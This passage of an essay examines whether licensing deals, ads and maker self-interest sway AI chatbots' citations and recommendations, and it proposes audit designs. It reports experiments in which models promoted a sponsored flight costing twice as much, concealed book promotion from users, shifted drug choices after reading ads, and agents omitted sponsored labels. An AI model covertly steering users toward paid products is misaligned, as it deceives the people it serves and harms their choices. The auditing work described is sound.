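*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), which covers two million citations across 10,000 web pages, reports that several popular marketing techniques made no material difference to citations once the researchers controlled for the authority of the site. These techniques were structured-data markup, question-and-answer blocks, short summaries and fast loading. Marketers' case studies seem to show gains because big brands use these techniques more and get more citations anyway. Matching a page's content to the way people word their prompts still helped.

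*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) similarly found that a one-standard-deviation increase in how well a page's title matched users' questions was associated with 13.5% more citations, compared with 6.6% for the same increase in one measure of the site's authority.

The null result for markup and the positive result for structure may be compatible, because a model reads a page's visible text but may never receive the markup in the page's code. That can't explain the null result for question-and-answer blocks, which are visible. The partisan sites that posed as local news also used this format, but matching voters' questions probably helped them more than the format did.

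Sellers may have to use such techniques to keep up with competitors. In *Incumbent Advantage*, citing an authority's endorsement helped a brand as much as a rating 0.17 points higher. When every brand cited one, the benefit to each fell from 0.802 to 0.007 on the study's scale, but a brand that didn't while the others did got no recommendations.

### Publishers with licensing deals

Licensing deals give AI companies access to articles and may give publishers better placement. According to Press Gazette, OpenAI has signed about 40, and its partners get large feature boxes in answers to some prompts. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations. But BuzzStream, which sells marketing software, cautions that these partners were already among the most widely cited outlets on the web.

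A before-and-after comparison deals with this problem. Suppose a partner's share of an assistant's news citations rises from 4% to 7% after a deal, while similar outlets without deals go from 4% to 5%. The estimated effect of the deal is:

(7 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 2 percentage points

The calculation assumes that without the deal, the partner's share would have risen by one point, as its peers' shares did. An auditor can check whether the partner's and peers' shares moved together in the months before the deal. The auditor also needs a lot of data. If the partner's shares before and after the deal were each based on 1,000 independent citations, the change between them would have a standard error of about one point. An estimate of two points would then be barely significant, even if the peers' shares had no error.

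If the assistant gives the partner a citation that a peer would otherwise have received, the deal also lowers the peer's share, so the formula counts that citation twice. Using many peers reduces this error by spreading the losses among them.

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), a study of Google's opt-out from AI Overviews, applies this design to publishers that refuse access. It compares how citation rates changed after August 31 for sites that do and don't block Google-Extended, a control over Google's use of their content for AI. For 3,014 publishers and news sites that had written the block by hand, the estimated effect of blocking was a gain of 0.24 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.1 to 1.5. There is no sign that blocking reduced their citations, and a loss of more than about a point is unlikely.

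The results for all sites show that such comparisons can be fragile. The researchers estimated a gain of 1.10 points when they counted at most 50 results per site, but a loss of 2.60 points when they counted every result. Without the ten largest sites, the loss became an insignificant gain of 0.56 points. Blocking sites may also have been gaining on the others by about 0.60 points before August 31. Studies of licensing deals are likely to have the same problems because AI companies have signed deals with many of the largest publishers.

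### What the snapshots show

The published studies of publisher deals mostly compare outlets at a single point in time. The clearest sign of an effect comes from Germany, where OpenAI has a partnership with the publisher Axel Springer. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* compared ChatGPT's web interface with its API. According to The Decoder, two Axel Springer sites, welt.de and bild.de, supplied about 13% of the references in the web interface and 2% in the API.

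The deal may not explain the whole gap, because public broadcasters also made up a larger share of sources in the web interface (34.6% against 12.2%). But a comparison between companies supports the same conclusion. Fink & Fuchs' *The new gatekeepers* describes a study by the think tank Agora in which ChatGPT cited Welt.de more often than the other nine outlets in the top ten combined. The most-cited outlets on Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews were all public broadcasters.

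Welt and Bild are conservative, so a commercial deal could also have produced a political slant. But The Decoder reports that the average political leaning of the outlets ChatGPT cited was close to that of the German population, so an auditor who measured only political leaning would have found nothing unusual.

British evidence is weaker. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), a think tank's analysis of 100 news queries, found that ChatGPT used the Guardian, an OpenAI partner, in 58% of its answers, while Gemini used it in 53%. OpenAI's deal can't have affected Gemini, so most of the Guardian's prominence on ChatGPT probably had another cause, unless Google had its own reasons to favor the newspaper.

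OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) covers 129.3 million citations from June 2026. On ChatGPT, pages from OpenAI's partners averaged 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from unlicensed news publishers. Pages from publishers that had signed only with OpenAI averaged 112% more citations than unlicensed publishers' pages on ChatGPT and 45% more on other platforms. Dividing 2.12 by 1.45 gives an advantage of about 46% specific to ChatGPT. Google's AI Overviews cited pages from Google's partners slightly less often than pages from unlicensed publishers, and Perplexity cited its own partners' pages no more often.

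The two companies sell services to public relations teams, and they describe their results as associations. Their measure covers only pages cited at least once, so it misses any effect on whether a page gets cited. Product lists, buying guides and reviews received 58.8% of licensed publishers' citations, while dated news articles received 5.1%. A publisher deal may therefore influence what people buy more than what news they read.

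Access to a site doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will cite it often. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Google have agreements for real-time access to Reddit. But *What Drives AI Citations?* found that Reddit accounted for 13.1% of Gemini's citations and only 2.2% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT rarely cited the Reddit threads it retrieved, even when they ranked as high as other pages.

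### Secret contracts

Commercial slant is harder to test than political slant when the cause is a contract that outsiders can't read. Anyone can look up a party's platform, but OtterlyAI and PressRanger found public values for only two of 91 licensing deals. A Reuters Institute researcher told Poynter (2024) that preferential linking was probably part of publishers' deals with OpenAI. If so, outsiders testing for its effects would need to know which products the preferential linking covers and when it starts. A before-and-after study that used the announcement date could miss an effect that began six months later.

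European regulators may be able to help. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT is therefore now subject to the Digital Services Act's rules on data access and must undergo independent audits. Even if OpenAI's contracts stayed secret, logs of how often ChatGPT retrieves and cites each partner would provide much of the same information.

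### Ads beside the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had expanded to several other countries by August. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads "do not influence the answers" and that they are labeled and visually separate from answers. The company also bars ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Advertisers can't see users' chats, but ChatGPT uses current and past chats to choose ads.

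To check the claim about answers, an auditor needs comparable answers with and without ads. OpenAI makes these easy to get by letting free-tier users turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. An auditor could turn ads off in a random half of their free accounts, ask the same shopping questions from every account, and compare how often the two groups' answers recommend advertised brands.

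Most answers would have no ad, which makes any effect on recommendations hard to detect. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a rate of 10% to 14% of sessions for product questions. If ads appeared with 12% of answers and raised an advertised brand's chance of a recommendation from 30% to 35% in those answers, the overall difference would be only 0.6 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 90,000 answers per group. An advertiser would need far fewer if it turned its own campaign on and off at random and asked questions that reliably bring up its ad.

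KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), a marketing blog post, says that 88% of advertisers are not cited in the answers beside their ads. This is weak support for OpenAI's claim because we don't know how often the same companies would be cited if they did not advertise.

Auditors should also test the app, not just the API. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put identical shopping questions to ChatGPT's web interface and API moments apart, the two shared only 12% of the websites they displayed. Each question also needs repeating, because ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews called a product "best" on some tries but not others for 27% to 40% of questions asked three times.

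### When the model reads the ad

Separating ads from answers matters because ads in a model's input can change its answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports an experiment with 12 models and 33 physician-written clinical cases. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers when shown a clearly labeled ad, up from 35% without one.

The effect of the ads varied by company. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026) reports increases of more than 20 points for three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, but no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models. The ads shifted choices among acceptable drugs, which makes the influence hard to spot in a single answer. They did not lead models to recommend an unproven supplement or an unsuitable treatment.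 Only 29.9% of answers mentioned the ad.

The researchers put the ad directly into the prompt, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT's ads have this effect. If the ad isn't in the input of the model that writes the answer, the effect can't arise this way.

In Allouah and colleagues' mock store, a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product. The drug ads may have had a different effect because they included arguments for the drug, while the tag gave no information about the product. When models chose the advertised drug, their explanations repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers.

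A company could also tell its model to promote a product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. It largely replicated this finding with 12 models, but the sponsored recommendations stopped when the user asked for a table in a request of about 30 tokens.

An audit can't rely on complaints from users, because they may not notice when a chatbot is promoting products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book with a chatbot's help and then tried to identify the promoted titles. Their average accuracy was 17.9% when the chatbot actively promoted books and 9.5% when it also concealed the promotion.

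Disclosure gets harder when an agent stands between the ad and the person. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies ads in the results that outside tools return to agents. It checks for a sponsored label, the advertiser's identity, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship and separation from ordinary results. An auditor should check the agent's final answer for the same five things, because the agent may leave out a label it was given.

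### Favoring the maker

A company that sells both an AI curator and other products has an incentive to favor itself. Amazon's Buy Box algorithm, which picks the default seller for a product, is an example outside language models. Khan and colleagues found that it heavily favored offers that Amazon sold or shipped, while the language models they tested gave more weight to price and ratings.

There is little direct evidence on commercial slant in language models. Khan and colleagues cite research showing that models acting as judges prefer their own writing, but this doesn't show that they prefer their maker's products. In one example from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, Google's AI Overview named an Oppo phone as the best for photos, although Google also makes phones. A single answer can't rule out a slant.

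Swapping names would work here too, but the auditor has to compare several companies' models. Suppose companies A and B each make an assistant and an office suite, and the auditor gives the two suites identical descriptions and prices. A's assistant picks A's suite 60% of the time, which could reflect A's good reputation. If B's assistant picks A's suite 50% of the time, the ten-point gap suggests that at least one assistant favors its maker. If an assistant from a third company that makes no office suite picked A's suite 59% of the time, B's assistant would be more likely to be the biased one.

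Such a gap wouldn't prove that anyone at B intended it. B may have trained its model on its own help pages and advertisements, which would make the model more favorable to B's products than rival models are. The effect on a buyer is the same either way, but intent could matter a great deal to a regulator, and establishing it would probably require B's training data and internal instructions.
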